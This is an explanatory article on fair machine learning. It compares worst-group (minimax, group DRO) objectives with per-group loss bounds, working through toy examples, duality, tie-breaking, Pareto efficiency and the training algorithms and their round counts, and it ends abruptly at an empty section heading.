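# Worst-group objectives compared with per-group limits on harm

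## What are a worst-group objective and a per-group bound?

Training a machine learning model usually means choosing, from a family of candidates, the one with the smallest average error. That model can still do badly for one group of people, such as speakers with a particular accent or patients with a rare form of a disease. Researchers have two common ways of correcting for this. A worst-group objective minimizes the largest error any group suffers. A per-group bound keeps average error as the quantity to minimize, but adds the condition that no group's error may exceed a set limit. The two are closely related mathematically, but only the bound requires someone to choose a number in advance.

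### Groups and losses

A model here is any rule that takes a case (a recording, a loan application, a photograph) and returns a prediction. A loss function scores each prediction, with 0 for a perfect one and larger numbers for worse ones. The simplest loss function assigns 1 to a mistake and 0 to a correct answer, so the average loss equals the error rate.

A group is a named set of people or cases whose outcomes someone wants to track. The group loss of a model h on group g, written L_g(h), is the average loss over the members of g. The average loss L(h) is taken over the whole population. If every case belongs to exactly one group, L(h) is the average of the group losses, weighted by each group's share of the population, p_g.

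Groups often overlap, since the same person has an age, a sex and an income. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, point out that d ways of dividing people in two give 2^d intersectional groups, so ten give 1,024. This overlap is one reason not to train a separate model for each group. Another is that lenders and insurers may not be allowed to feed a protected attribute into a model, as Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) note in *Minimax Group Fairness*. Both methods avoid this legal problem because they need group labels only during training, to tally the losses.

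Reinforcement learning replaces the model with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of taking each available action in each situation. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses reward to score how well the policy does its task and cost to score how unsafe its behaviour is. Group cost, the average cost that falls on a group, therefore corresponds to group loss in other settings.

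### How an average hides a group

Each group's contribution to the average loss is its share of the population times its own loss. If a group makes up 10% of people and its loss rises by 0.10, the average rises by only 0.01. Reducing everyone else's loss by slightly more than 0.01 cancels out that increase.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built an image set that shows the effect clearly. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching bird to background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land, so a model that misclassified only those 56 would still score 98.8% on the training set. A network trained in the ordinary way, for average performance, reached 97.3% accuracy on new images overall but 60.0% on its worst group.

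The same thing happens in recent commercial and research systems, not just with that artificial data set and old network. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight data sets, they compared the word error rate (roughly, the percentage of words a system gets wrong) for standard accents with the rate for the worst-served minority accent. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over the years in only two of the eight data sets. They attribute this partly to the benchmarks. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that the developers reported took any account of accent diversity, and when minority accents make up a very small share of the test recordings, errors on them barely affect the overall error rate.

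An average can also hide harm to a large group. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed the top two layers from the speech encoder of a large recogniser to reduce the computation it needs. The overall word error rate improved slightly, from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, even though they supplied more of the recordings than any other group (7,799 of 26,417). Gains elsewhere, mainly among Native American speakers, outweighed their loss in the total. The study trained each version only once, so the 0.9-point change might look different on a second run. That caveat applies less to the gap that existed before any layers were removed, when Black speakers already had twice the error rate of Asian speakers.

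### The two problems side by side

The worst-group objective is the problem

minimise, over models h, the largest group loss max_g L_g(h).

The per-group bound gives the problem

minimise, over models h, the average loss L(h), subject to L_g(h) ≤ γ_g for every group g.

The limits γ_g can differ from group to group, or one common limit γ can cover everybody.

Suppose that group A is 90% of people, group B is the other 10%, and only three models are available.

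| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Model 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Someone minimising average loss would choose model 1, under which B's loss is eight times A's. The worst-group objective depends only on the last column and leads to model 3. A bound of 0.20 on each group's loss rules out model 1 and leads to model 2, which has a lower average loss than model 3. No model meets a bound of 0.15.

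A set of bounds is feasible if at least one available model satisfies all of them. A common bound for every group is feasible exactly when it is at least γ*, the smallest worst-group loss that any available model can achieve. Here γ* is 0.18. Minimizing the worst-group loss therefore also determines which common bounds are feasible.

Moving from model 2 to model 3 lowers B's loss by 0.02 and raises A's by 0.08, and A has nine times as many people. The worst-group objective still favours model 3, because it counts only the largest loss. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, identify this with the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion, which ranks arrangements by how the worst-off fare. Someone who instead sets a bound of 0.20 judges that a loss of 0.20 is tolerable and that models within the bound should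 be compared by average loss. Separate bounds can also protect A, since limits of 0.12 for A and 0.20 for B exclude model 3.

Neither problem requires equal losses. Model 3 has them, but a worst-group solution need not, and Diana and colleagues argue against making equality the aim. If a model has the same loss on every group, that loss is its largest, so it cannot be below γ*. The worst-group solution keeps every group's loss at or below γ*. So no group does better under equal losses than under the worst-group solution, and some may do worse.

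The worst-group objective leaves ties. A fourth model with losses of 0.12 on A and 0.18 on B would score 0.18, the same as model 3, although it is better for A and no worse for B. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) deals with this by admitting only Pareto-efficient models, meaning those for which no other model does at least as well on every group and better on at least one. The paper describes such a model as doing "no unnecessary harm". With a bound of 0.18, this tie doesn't arise because the fourth model has the lower average loss.

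Some groups are harder to predict than others, so researchers sometimes measure regret instead of loss. A model's regret on a group is its loss on that group minus the lowest loss any available model achieves on it. With the original three models, the lowest losses are 0.05 for A and 0.18 for B. Model 1 then has regrets of 0 on A and 0.22 on B, model 2 has 0.05 and 0.02, and model 3 has 0.13 and 0. Minimising the largest regret would select model 2.

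### Group DRO and the worst mixture

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, also solves the worst-group problem, but it starts from a different way of writing it. Give each group a weight q_g, with no weight negative and all of them summing to one, and take the weighted average of the group losses. Now imagine an opponent who sees the model and then sets the weights so as to make that average as large as possible. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and the opponent reaches the largest by putting all the weight on the worst group. So, for any model,

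max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(h) = max_g L_g(h).

For model 2, the population's own weights give 0.11, equal weights give 0.15, and putting all the weight on B gives 0.20, the most that any weights can give. Sagawa and colleagues state this in terms of linear programming. A linear function over the set of weights reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, and each corner puts all the weight on a single group. This argument requires the loss to be a plain average over cases. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) treats losses that are ratios of two averages, so the argument does not apply to them.

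Each choice of weights describes a population with the same groups in different proportions, which is where the word "robust" comes from. If the shares of A and B were reversed, the average loss of model 1 would rise from 0.085 to 0.365, while the average loss of model 3 would stay at 0.18, as it does for any mix. This protection covers changes in the proportions of the groups but not changes in what the people within a group are like.

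### Multipliers

The per-group bound has a weighted form too. Instead of treating the limit as a wall, one can add to the average loss a charge for going over it:

L(h) + Σ_g λ_g (L_g(h) − γ_g), with every λ_g ≥ 0.

The number λ_g is the multiplier for group g. Diana and colleagues show that when groups do not overlap, this amounts to giving group g a total weight of p_g + λ_g, where p_g is its population share. In group DRO, by contrast, the weights replace the population shares and can give a group no weight.

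In the example, we put a multiplier λ on B's bound alone. The term in γ is the same for all three models, so we leave it out. Model 1 then scores 0.085 + 0.40λ, model 2 scores 0.11 + 0.20λ and model 3 scores 0.18 + 0.18λ. Model 1 has the lowest score when λ is below 0.125, model 2 when λ is between 0.125 and 3.5, and model 3 when λ is above 3.5.

At the optimum, a multiplier is the rate at which average loss rises as the bound tightens. Three models are too few to show this rate, because the best choice jumps from one model to the next. To get intermediate results, researchers often use a randomised model, a probability distribution over several trained models from which the system draws one to use. A fair coin toss between models 1 and 2 gives B an expected loss of 0.30 and an average loss of 0.0975, and no other mixture has a lower average loss under a bound of 0.30. Tightening the bound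 to 0.29 raises the average by 0.00125, a rate of 0.125 per unit. Between bounds of 0.20 and 0.18, the rate is 3.5, or 28 times as high. A multiplier of zero means that the bound doesn't raise average loss, as with a limit of 0.20 on A's loss, which all three models meet anyway. B's loss of 0.30 in the coin-toss case is only an average over the draw, and half the time B gets model 1 and a loss of 0.40.

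### Where the two formulations came from

Distributionally robust optimization means choosing the decision whose worst expected loss, over a stated set of probability distributions, is smallest. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, illustrate the motive with a firm planning its stock, where surges in demand are rare in the firm's records but very expensive if it runs short. The result depends heavily on which distributions are in the set. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied a popular choice, every distribution within a fixed statistical distance of the training data. They proved that in classification this tends to produce the classifier that is best for the training data, so the extra caution achieves nothing. They proposed allowing only shifts with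 some known structure, such as changes in the mixture of known groups. Sagawa and colleagues, who applied the group DRO setting to large neural networks, credit the setting to Hu, Niu and colleagues and to a 2019 paper by Oren and others.

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, arrived at the same objective from a practical problem. When a company trains one model on data spread over many phones, each source's weight depends on accidents such as which devices were charging or online, so it is unclear why the model should be optimized for that mixture. They also showed that even unlimited data would not solve this problem. In their example, one source always produces label 1 and the other produces labels 0 and 1 with equal probability. A model fitted to an equal mixture of the two predicts label 1 with probability 3/4. Its average logarithmic loss on the second source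 is about 0.84, whereas predicting 1/2 would give a loss of about 0.69 on each source. Martinez and colleagues brought the worst-group objective into the fairness literature the following year.

*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) uses two fairness definitions from earlier literature, one of which is the per-group bound, under the name "bounded group loss". Agarwal and colleagues allowed a separate limit for each group, and had in mind services such as speech and face recognition, where every group must get good service. They placed this definition within a wider framework that Alabi and others had published in 2018, and remarked that by duality the bound is equivalent to max-min fairness, which is true under certain conditions. Diana and colleagues then set out the worst-group and per-group problems together. They treated the bound as a relaxation in which γ can take any value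 at or above γ*, because a small increase in γ can sometimes greatly reduce average loss. In the three-model example, raising the bound from 0.18 to 0.20 lowers the average loss from 0.18 to 0.11.

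## When do the two lead to the same model?

The worst-group objective is itself a problem with bounds, one in which the bound is the quantity to minimise. For any model h, the smallest number t that none of its group losses exceeds is its largest group loss. Looking for the model whose largest loss is smallest is therefore the same as solving

minimise, over models h and numbers t, the number t, subject to L_g(h) ≤ t for every group g.

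In the three-model example, the smallest t is 0.40 for model 1, 0.20 for model 2 and 0.18 for model 3, so the solution is model 3 with t = γ* = 0.18. The constraints are the same as for a common bound, with t in place of γ, but the objective is to minimize t instead of average loss.

Eaton and colleagues make the same connection in reinforcement learning, starting from the bounded problem. They maximise total reward while ensuring that every group receives at least α, and observe that maximising α instead gives the max-min problem. They also describe the solution of their bounded problem as a max-min solution, which is true only if α is as high as it can go. In terms of losses, a bound of 0.20 leads to model 2, whose largest group loss is above γ*.

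### Where a common bound falls

Suppose that one limit γ applies to every group. Let γ_max be the largest group loss of the model with the lowest average loss, which is 0.40 in the example. (If several models tie for the lowest average, take the one whose largest group loss is smallest.)

If γ is below γ*, no model qualifies, as with the bound of 0.15 earlier.

If γ equals γ*, the models that satisfy the bound are exactly the worst-group optima, and we choose the one with the lowest average loss. Among the original three models, that is model 3. The same rule broke the tie between model 3 and the fourth model in the previous section.

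If γ is at least γ_max, the model with the lowest average loss already meets the limit, so the limit has no effect. Limits of 0.40 and 0.60 both lead to model 1. Diana and colleagues therefore treat γ_max as the largest limit anyone would want to set, and they vary γ between γ* and γ_max to trace the tradeoff.

When γ is between those two values, the two problems have different solutions. If randomised models are allowed, the solution under per-group limits has a largest group loss of exactly γ. If it were lower, mixing in a little of the model with the lowest average loss would reduce the average without breaking the limit. Some group therefore has a loss above γ*, in return for a lower average. At γ = 0.19, for instance, the best choice is an even mixture of models 2 and 3, with an average loss of 0.145.

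The two lead to the same model when one model is best for every group at once. Martinez and colleagues worked out when this happens for two standard classification losses, assuming unlimited data and no restriction on the model. For any set of group weights, the best predictor averages the groups' label probabilities for each combination of features, giving a group more weight where its members are more common. The groups' best predictions therefore conflict only on cases that look the same to the model but have different label probabilities in different groups. There are no such cases if the label depends on the features in the same way in every group, and hardly any if the features reveal the group almost perfectly. Ordinary training then serves each group about as well as any method could, and every feasible common bound gives the same model.

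### The equivalence by duality

The remark by Agarwal and colleagues that duality makes the bound equivalent to max-min fairness comes with a qualification. The equivalent problem, as they put it, minimises the worst group's loss "while maintaining good overall loss". One can write that out. A common bound amounts to a single condition, max_g L_g(h) ≤ γ, so it needs only one multiplier μ, and the weighted form is

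minimise L(h) + μ · max_g L_g(h).

If the losses are convex or the models are randomised, every γ above γ* has a μ for which the bounded solution also solves this problem. In the three-model example, the choice changes from model 1 to model 2 at μ = 0.125 and from model 2 to model 3 at μ = 3.5. These values are the same as before because no group does worse than B under any of the models. As μ grows without limit, average loss matters less until it only breaks ties, whereas the pure worst-group objective doesn't use it even for that.

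Without convexity or randomisation, the equivalence can fail. Suppose we add a fourth model to the original three, with losses of 0.08 on A and 0.32 on B, and a single model must serve everybody. A bound of 0.32 selects the new model, whose average loss of 0.104 is lower than model 2's. No value of μ selects it, because it beats model 1 only when μ is above about 0.24 and model 2 only when μ is below 0.05.

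### What the worst-group objective leaves undecided

Ties are a more serious problem with more than two groups. In a new example, groups A, B and C make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the population, and no available model brings C's loss below 0.30.

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.30 |
| Model Q | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.208 | 0.30 |
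| Model R | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.231 | 0.30 |

All three models are worst-group optima, but R is worse than P, which more than halves A's loss without raising B's or C's. Group DRO can still end up with R, because once the opponent has put all the weight on C, the weighted loss is 0.30 for all three models and A's loss doesn't affect it.

R is therefore not Pareto-efficient, or efficient for short. It is only weakly efficient, the term De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) use in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* when no alternative improves every objective at once. R qualifies because no alternative helps C. A worst-group optimum is always at least weakly efficient, since a model that lowered every group's loss would also lower the largest loss. The worst-group objective guarantees only weak efficiency, as Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) point out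 in *Maximin Relative Improvement*.

The per-group bound does better here. If the groups don't overlap and together cover the population, no other model can improve on the bounded solution for one group without doing worse for another. A model that did so would also meet every limit and have a lower average loss, but the bounded solution already has the lowest average loss of any model that meets the limits. This argument requires the average to give every group a positive weight. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, by Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), relies on the same property of weighted sums.

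Tanji and colleagues also criticise fairness constraints and penalties for producing inefficient models, which may look like a contradiction. They trained logistic regressions on three samples of US employment data with a penalty on a measure of individual fairness. As they varied the penalty's strength, the models moved well away from the efficient tradeoff between men's and women's losses. But that penalty can rise when both groups' losses fall, whereas a limit on the group losses cannot rule out such an improvement.

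Han and colleagues prove that if the loss is strictly convex, every weakly efficient outcome is efficient, so the worst-group optimum has no waste to remove. This is because averaging two different models gives each group a loss strictly below the average of its two losses. If one model matched another on group C and beat it on group A, the model halfway between them would beat the second on both. When the group losses are strictly convex in the model's parameters, the worst-group optimum is also unique, so a common bound set at γ* returns the same model. Linear regression with squared error usually meets this condition, but large neural networks generally don't.

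A worst-group optimum can be inefficient under ordinary convexity, although Tanji and colleagues state otherwise. Suppose the labels in one group are coin tosses that no feature predicts. Every classifier then has an error of 0.5 on that group, and this constant loss is convex. Any model with an error of at most 0.5 on the other groups is therefore a worst-group optimum, even if another model would do much better on them.

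### Breaking the ties

Martinez and colleagues' Pareto requirement rules out R. With two groups and randomised models, it leaves only one possible outcome. Two different efficient optima would have to put different groups at γ*, and mixing them would bring both groups below it, which is impossible. With three groups, it can leave more than one outcome. P and Q are both efficient, but P is better for A and Q is better for B. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that neither the model nor its group losses need be unique.

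One way to choose is by average loss, as a bound at γ* does, which selects P. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, ask why concern for the worst-off should end once a single group's loss is fixed. Their alternative, lexicographic minimax, minimises the largest group loss, then the second largest among the models that remain, and so on. The second-largest loss is 0.25 under P and 0.20 under Q, so this rule selects Q. This choice lowers the second-largest loss by 0.05 but raises average loss by 0.073, a trade-off similar to the one the plain worst-group objective made in selecting model 3 over model 2.

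Lexicographic minimax also uses bounds. In *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024), Abernethy, Schapire and Syed describe the usual procedure, stated here for losses instead of rewards. It minimises the largest loss, then the second-largest, and so on, and the minimum from each step becomes a limit in the steps that follow. The outcome is always efficient. It is also unique if the set of achievable losses is convex and compact, as it is for mixtures of finitely many models.

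A tiny error in the first step can greatly change the later ones. In an example from *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, one model has losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups, and the other has 0.5 + 2α, 0 and 0.5, where α is very small. When α = 0.01, using only the first model minimizes the largest loss, so that is the exact answer. But if someone estimates this minimum as 0.51 instead of 0.50, an even mixture of the two models becomes admissible, with losses of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.25, and the rule prefers it. An error of 0.01 has raised the third group's loss from 0 to 0.25.

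Abernethy and colleagues prove that, for mixtures of finitely many models, the procedure approaches the right answer as the error allowed at each step shrinks, though this does not hold for every convex set. How small the error must be depends on the models. In the example, an error of ε allows a weight of up to ε/2α on the second model, so ε must be small compared with α.

Breaking ties by average loss doesn't avoid this sensitivity. If the three groups made up 10%, 80% and 10% of the population, raising a common bound from 0.50 to 0.51 would cut the average loss from 0.45 to 0.276 and change the model in the same way. The two formulations give the same model when the bound is γ*, but they can give very different models when it is slightly higher.

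### Separate bounds, and shifted losses

Because a common limit is the same for every group, it cannot select some models that separate limits can. In the P, Q and R example, no common limit selects Q. P meets any limit of 0.30 or more and has a lower average loss than Q, and no model meets a smaller limit. A separate limit of 0.20 on group B excludes P and R and leaves Q.

The same method reaches any efficient outcome if we set each group's limit at exactly the loss that the desired model gives it. Any other model within all the limits must then give every group the same loss, because a lower loss for any group would make it an improvement on an efficient model. De Weer and colleagues use a version of this result in engineering design, where the competing quantities include a structure's volume and its stiffness. They also note that, in practice, limits can turn out to be impossible to meet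 or too loose to matter.

The worst-group objective can reach these outcomes too if one changes what it compares. Replace each constraint L_g(h) ≤ t with

L_g(h) ≤ a_g + t · r_g,

where a_g shifts the group's loss and r_g, a positive number, rescales it. Minimising t now minimises the largest value of (L_g(h) − a_g)/r_g. To reach a particular efficient model, set each a_g to that model's loss on group g. The model achieves t = 0, and a negative t would require a model that was better for every group. But this gives up the main convenience of the worst-group objective, since someone must now choose a number for each group.

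Shifts and limits with the same values behave differently when those values don't exactly match an efficient outcome. None of the original three models meets limits of 0.04 on A and 0.17 on B. With the same values as shifts and every r_g equal to 1, the largest excess is 0.23 for model 1, 0.06 for model 2 and 0.14 for model 3, so the objective returns model 2. If the limits are loosened to 0.45 on both groups, model 1 meets them and the limit-based method returns it. The objective with shifts of 0.45 still minimizes the largest loss and returns model 3.

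Regret is a shift of this kind, with a_g set to the group's lowest achievable loss. Han and colleagues rescale the loss as well as shifting it. Their relative improvement is the reduction in a group's loss from a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, divided by the largest reduction possible for that group. They then maximise the smallest relative improvement across groups.

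The choice of scale can matter a lot. In one of their examples, a linear model predicts income from age for white and non-white workers in North Dakota, and the possible reduction in loss is about ten times as large for non-white workers. Minimising the largest regret achieved 82% of the possible reduction for non-white workers but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline (−74%). Maximising the smallest relative improvement achieved 57% of the possible reduction for both groups. Imbalances were common in their data. Across 400 combinations of state, predictor and grouping by race or sex, the ratio of the two groups' possible reductions was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27% of cases.

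If the baseline is among the available models, maximizing the smallest relative improvement across groups also keeps each group's loss at or below its loss under the baseline, without an explicit limit. The baseline scores zero on every group, so the chosen model's smallest score must be at least zero.

### When harm is separate from usefulness

So far, the limits have applied to prediction error, and a model with low error in every group predicts well. Many other harms can be low even when a model is useless. A false-positive rate, for example, is the share of actual negatives that a model wrongly labels positive, such as people who would not reoffend but are labeled as likely to. A model that always predicts "no" has a false-positive rate of zero in every group, so it solves the worst-group problem for false positives perfectly even though it ignores its inputs.

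The repairs for ties do not help, because they add no reason to predict "yes". Always predicting "no" gives every group a rate of zero, which no model can lower, so it is both efficient and a lexicographic optimum.

A per-group bound gives a reason to prefer one model over another, because overall error remains the objective. Diana and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending within two years. Limiting every group's false-positive rate to zero gave an overall error of 0.44, and raising the limit to 0.05 reduced it to 0.39. Even with a limit of zero, minimizing overall error would favor a model that identified some reoffenders without any false alarms over one that never predicted reoffending.

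Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, discuss the problem for harms in general, including harms that decrease when a model selects more people. If the harm is a missed cancer, sending everybody for follow-up tests removes it. But they point out that unnecessary tests also do harm and that hospitals cannot test everybody.

Capping the total number of people selected, as the second answer suggests, is another way to make the worst-group objective meaningful. Suppose each group's harm falls steadily as more of its members are selected. The best solution then fills every place, because any unused places could go to the worst-off groups. It also equalises harm across groups, because a group with less harm than the others could give up some places to them. The cap does not help when harm rises with selection, as with false positives, because selecting nobody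 still satisfies it. Goethals and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of selections in that case.

One could also combine harm and usefulness in a single group loss, for example by adding each group's false-positive rate to some multiple of its rate of missed cases. A model that always answers "no" would then score badly, and the worst-group objective would work as before. But someone would have to decide how many false positives are as bad as one missed case, which is no easier than deciding how many false positives to allow.

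## How is each one trained?

Diana and colleagues treat each problem as a repeated game with two players. In every round, a learner fits a model to data weighted by group, and a regulator then resets the weights according to the model's loss on each group. The learner does ordinary training on weighted examples, which existing software can usually handle. The two methods differ in the formula the regulator uses to reset the weights.

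### The worst-group regulator

The weights q_g start at the groups' population shares. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner finds the model h with the smallest weighted loss, Σ_g q_g L_g(h).
2. The regulator multiplies each q_g by exp(η × L_g(h)), where η is a step size.

Only the proportions between the weights affect the learner, so we can rescale the weights to sum to one. In the three-model example, take η = 5. The weights start at 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and model 1 has the smallest weighted loss. Its losses are 0.05 on A and 0.40 on B, so A's weight grows by a factor of exp(0.25), or 1.28, and B's by exp(2), or 7.39. After rescaling, B's weight is 0.39, and model 2 now has the smallest weighted loss.

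| Round | Weight on B | Weighted loss, model 1 | Weighted loss, model 2 | Weighted loss, model 3 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.180 | Model 1 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.187 | 0.139 | 0.180 | Model 2 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.230 | 0.151 | 0.180 | Model 2 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.272 | 0.163 | 0.180 | Model 2 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.309 | 0.174 | 0.180 | Model 2 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.339 | 0.183 | 0.180 | Model 3 |

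Model 3 has the same loss on both groups, so from round 6 onwards the two weights grow by the same factor and the learner chooses model 3 every time.

This regulator responds only to differences between groups. If every loss in the example were 0.1 higher, or 0.01 lower, the weights would move in the same way. The weights still sum to one, and the group with the highest loss keeps gaining weight from the others, however low the losses are.

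### The bounded regulator

With a per-group bound, the regulator adjusts the multipliers λ_g, which all start at zero.

1. The learner finds the model with the smallest value of Σ_g (p_g + λ_g) L_g(h).
2. The regulator adds η × (L_g(h) − γ) to each λ_g, and resets any negative result to zero.

Suppose γ = 0.20 and η = 1. In round 1 both multipliers are zero, so the learner minimises average loss and chooses model 1. B's loss is 0.20 over the limit, which raises λ_B to 0.20. A's loss is under the limit, so λ_A stays at zero. In round 2 the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, and the weighted losses of the three models are 0.165, 0.15 and 0.216. The learner chooses model 2, B's loss is exactly at the limit, and λ_B stops changing. The learner chooses model 2 in all later rounds, whereas the worst-group regulator moved from model 2 to model 3.

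With a limit of 0.45, which model 1 already meets, the multipliers stay at zero and the method is the same as ordinary training. Whenever every group is under its limit, every positive multiplier shrinks.

With a limit of 0.30, the learner never settles on one model. Model 1 exceeds the limit by 0.10 on group B and model 2 is under it by 0.10, so λ_B goes 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20 and so on, and the learner chooses models 1, 1, 2, 1, 2. But it chooses the two models nearly equally often, and an even mixture of them is the best solution under this limit.

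### Why the output is a randomised model

Both algorithms therefore return the models from every round and use each with equal probability. The proofs rest on a 1996 theorem by Freund and Schapire. Suppose the learner always finds the best model for the current weights, and the regulator's average score over the rounds is within ε of what any fixed choice of weights would have scored. Then the average over the rounds is within ε of the game's solution. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for the last model alone. Under a limit of 0.30, for example, the last model after 100 rounds would be model 1, which has a loss of 0.40 on B.

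Early models also stay in the mixture. After 100 rounds of the worst-group game above, the mixture contains one copy of model 1, four of model 2 and 95 of model 3, so B's expected loss is 0.183, slightly above γ* = 0.18.

Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, call randomisation impractical because it requires storing and deploying many models. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, say it can also be problematic for decisions that strongly affect people. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, one can avoid randomising by averaging the parameters of all the models. The resulting model's loss on each group is no higher than the average of the original models' losses on that group.

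### How many rounds it takes

For K groups and a tolerance of ε, Diana and colleagues prove that the worst-group algorithm needs at most

ln K / (2ε²)

rounds to bring the largest group loss within ε of γ*. The bounded algorithm needs at most

(1/(4ε²)) × (1/ε² + 2K)²

rounds to bring the average loss within ε of the best possible and every group's loss within ε of its limit. With four groups and ε = 0.05, these come to about 277 and 16.6 million.

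The figure of 277 rounds uses the factor ln K, which assumes that all groups start with equal weight. The algorithm instead starts them with their population shares, so the standard bound has ln(1/p), where p is the share of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of the population, the bound is 921 rounds.

The much larger gap between the two counts comes mostly from the multipliers. Worst-group weights sum to one, but the bounded problem sets no maximum for the multipliers. The proof allows for multipliers up to 1/ε, which is 20 here. At that size, exceeding a limit by ε adds a penalty of 1, which equals the highest possible average loss, so the learner cannot gain by it. The regulator has to search this whole range in small steps.

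The multipliers have a ceiling if some model meets every limit with room to spare. With a limit of 0.20, model 3 has 0.02 to spare on both groups and an average loss 0.07 higher than model 2's, so the multipliers at the optimum cannot total more than 0.07/0.02 = 3.5. But *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) points out that this margin depends on the underlying population, so nobody knows it before training.

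Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm for per-group bounds keeps the total of the multipliers below a number B, which they set by hand. It splits B between the groups with an exponential formula like the worst-group one, but with one extra share that belongs to no group. That share grows when every group is under its limit, which lets all the multipliers shrink together. The algorithm needs at most 4B² ln(K + 1)/ν² rounds, where ν is the precision at which it stops. In any model it returns, average loss is at most 2ν above the best possible, and no group exceeds its limit by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. If a group would exceed its limit by more than that, the algorithm returns no model.

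Setting ν = 0.025 and B = 21 gives the same guarantee as before, a tolerance of 0.05 in both respects, in at most 4.5 million rounds. Halving the tolerance multiplies the worst-group bound by 4, this bound by about 15, and Diana and colleagues' bounded count by about 62.

These are all upper bounds, and real runs can be far shorter. In the three-model example with a limit of 0.20, the randomised model is within 0.05 of the limit after four rounds, while the formula gives an upper bound of 16.3 million. The worst-group run takes six rounds to get within 0.05 of γ*. So the formulas predict training time poorly, but they show that meeting a per-group limit is harder to guarantee than reaching a worst-group optimum.

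### One gradient step at a time

Each round above trains a model from start to finish, which is affordable for linear regression but not for a large network. Sagawa and colleagues replaced it with a single step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, in which each step adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on a few examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the steps of their group DRO algorithm:

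1. Pick a group, each with equal probability, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × the loss on the example), then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight.

This adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. For convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters and γ* shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps.

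Picking groups with equal probability wastes data. If there are ten groups and nearly all the weight is on one of them, nine steps in ten barely change the model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, put the number of examples this approach needs at about m² log m/ε² for m groups, and reduced it to m log m/ε². One of their methods draws an example from every group at each step. Another draws only one example per step and updates the weights using a technique from bandit problems, in which a gambler sees the payoff only of the machine just played. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) had already proposed picking the group according to the current weights, so that a heavily weighted group comes up more often, but Zhang and colleagues found a gap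 in its analysis.

Later work reduced the number of samples needed further, so that the number of groups, m, no longer multiplies the number needed to fit a single model. According to *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the best general bound is now the number needed for a single model plus about m log m, all divided by ε², and no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem.

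Abernethy and colleagues don't use weights. At each step they measure every group's loss on a fixed comparison set, draw an example from the group with the highest loss, and take a gradient step on it. With convex losses, this also converges at a rate of 1/√T, apart from the sampling error in the comparison set. A second version keeps weights, goes through all the data at every step, and converges at a rate of 1/T. Sagawa and colleagues had seen unstable training with an earlier algorithm that also picked the worst group each time. Both findings can hold because the proof is about the average of the parameters under convex losses, and individual steps can still swing from one group to another.

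A small change to this method gives a compromise with average loss. With probability p, one draws the example from the whole population instead of the worst group. This minimises

p · L(h) + (1 − p) · max_g L_g(h),

which is the weighted form from the previous section with μ = (1 − p)/p. On two small data sets, one about drug use and one about crime, Abernethy and colleagues found that varying p traced a similar tradeoff to varying γ in Diana and colleagues' algorithm. But p is a share of the training examples, so someone who wants a particular limit on a group's loss has to find the right p by trial and error.

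### When losses are not convex

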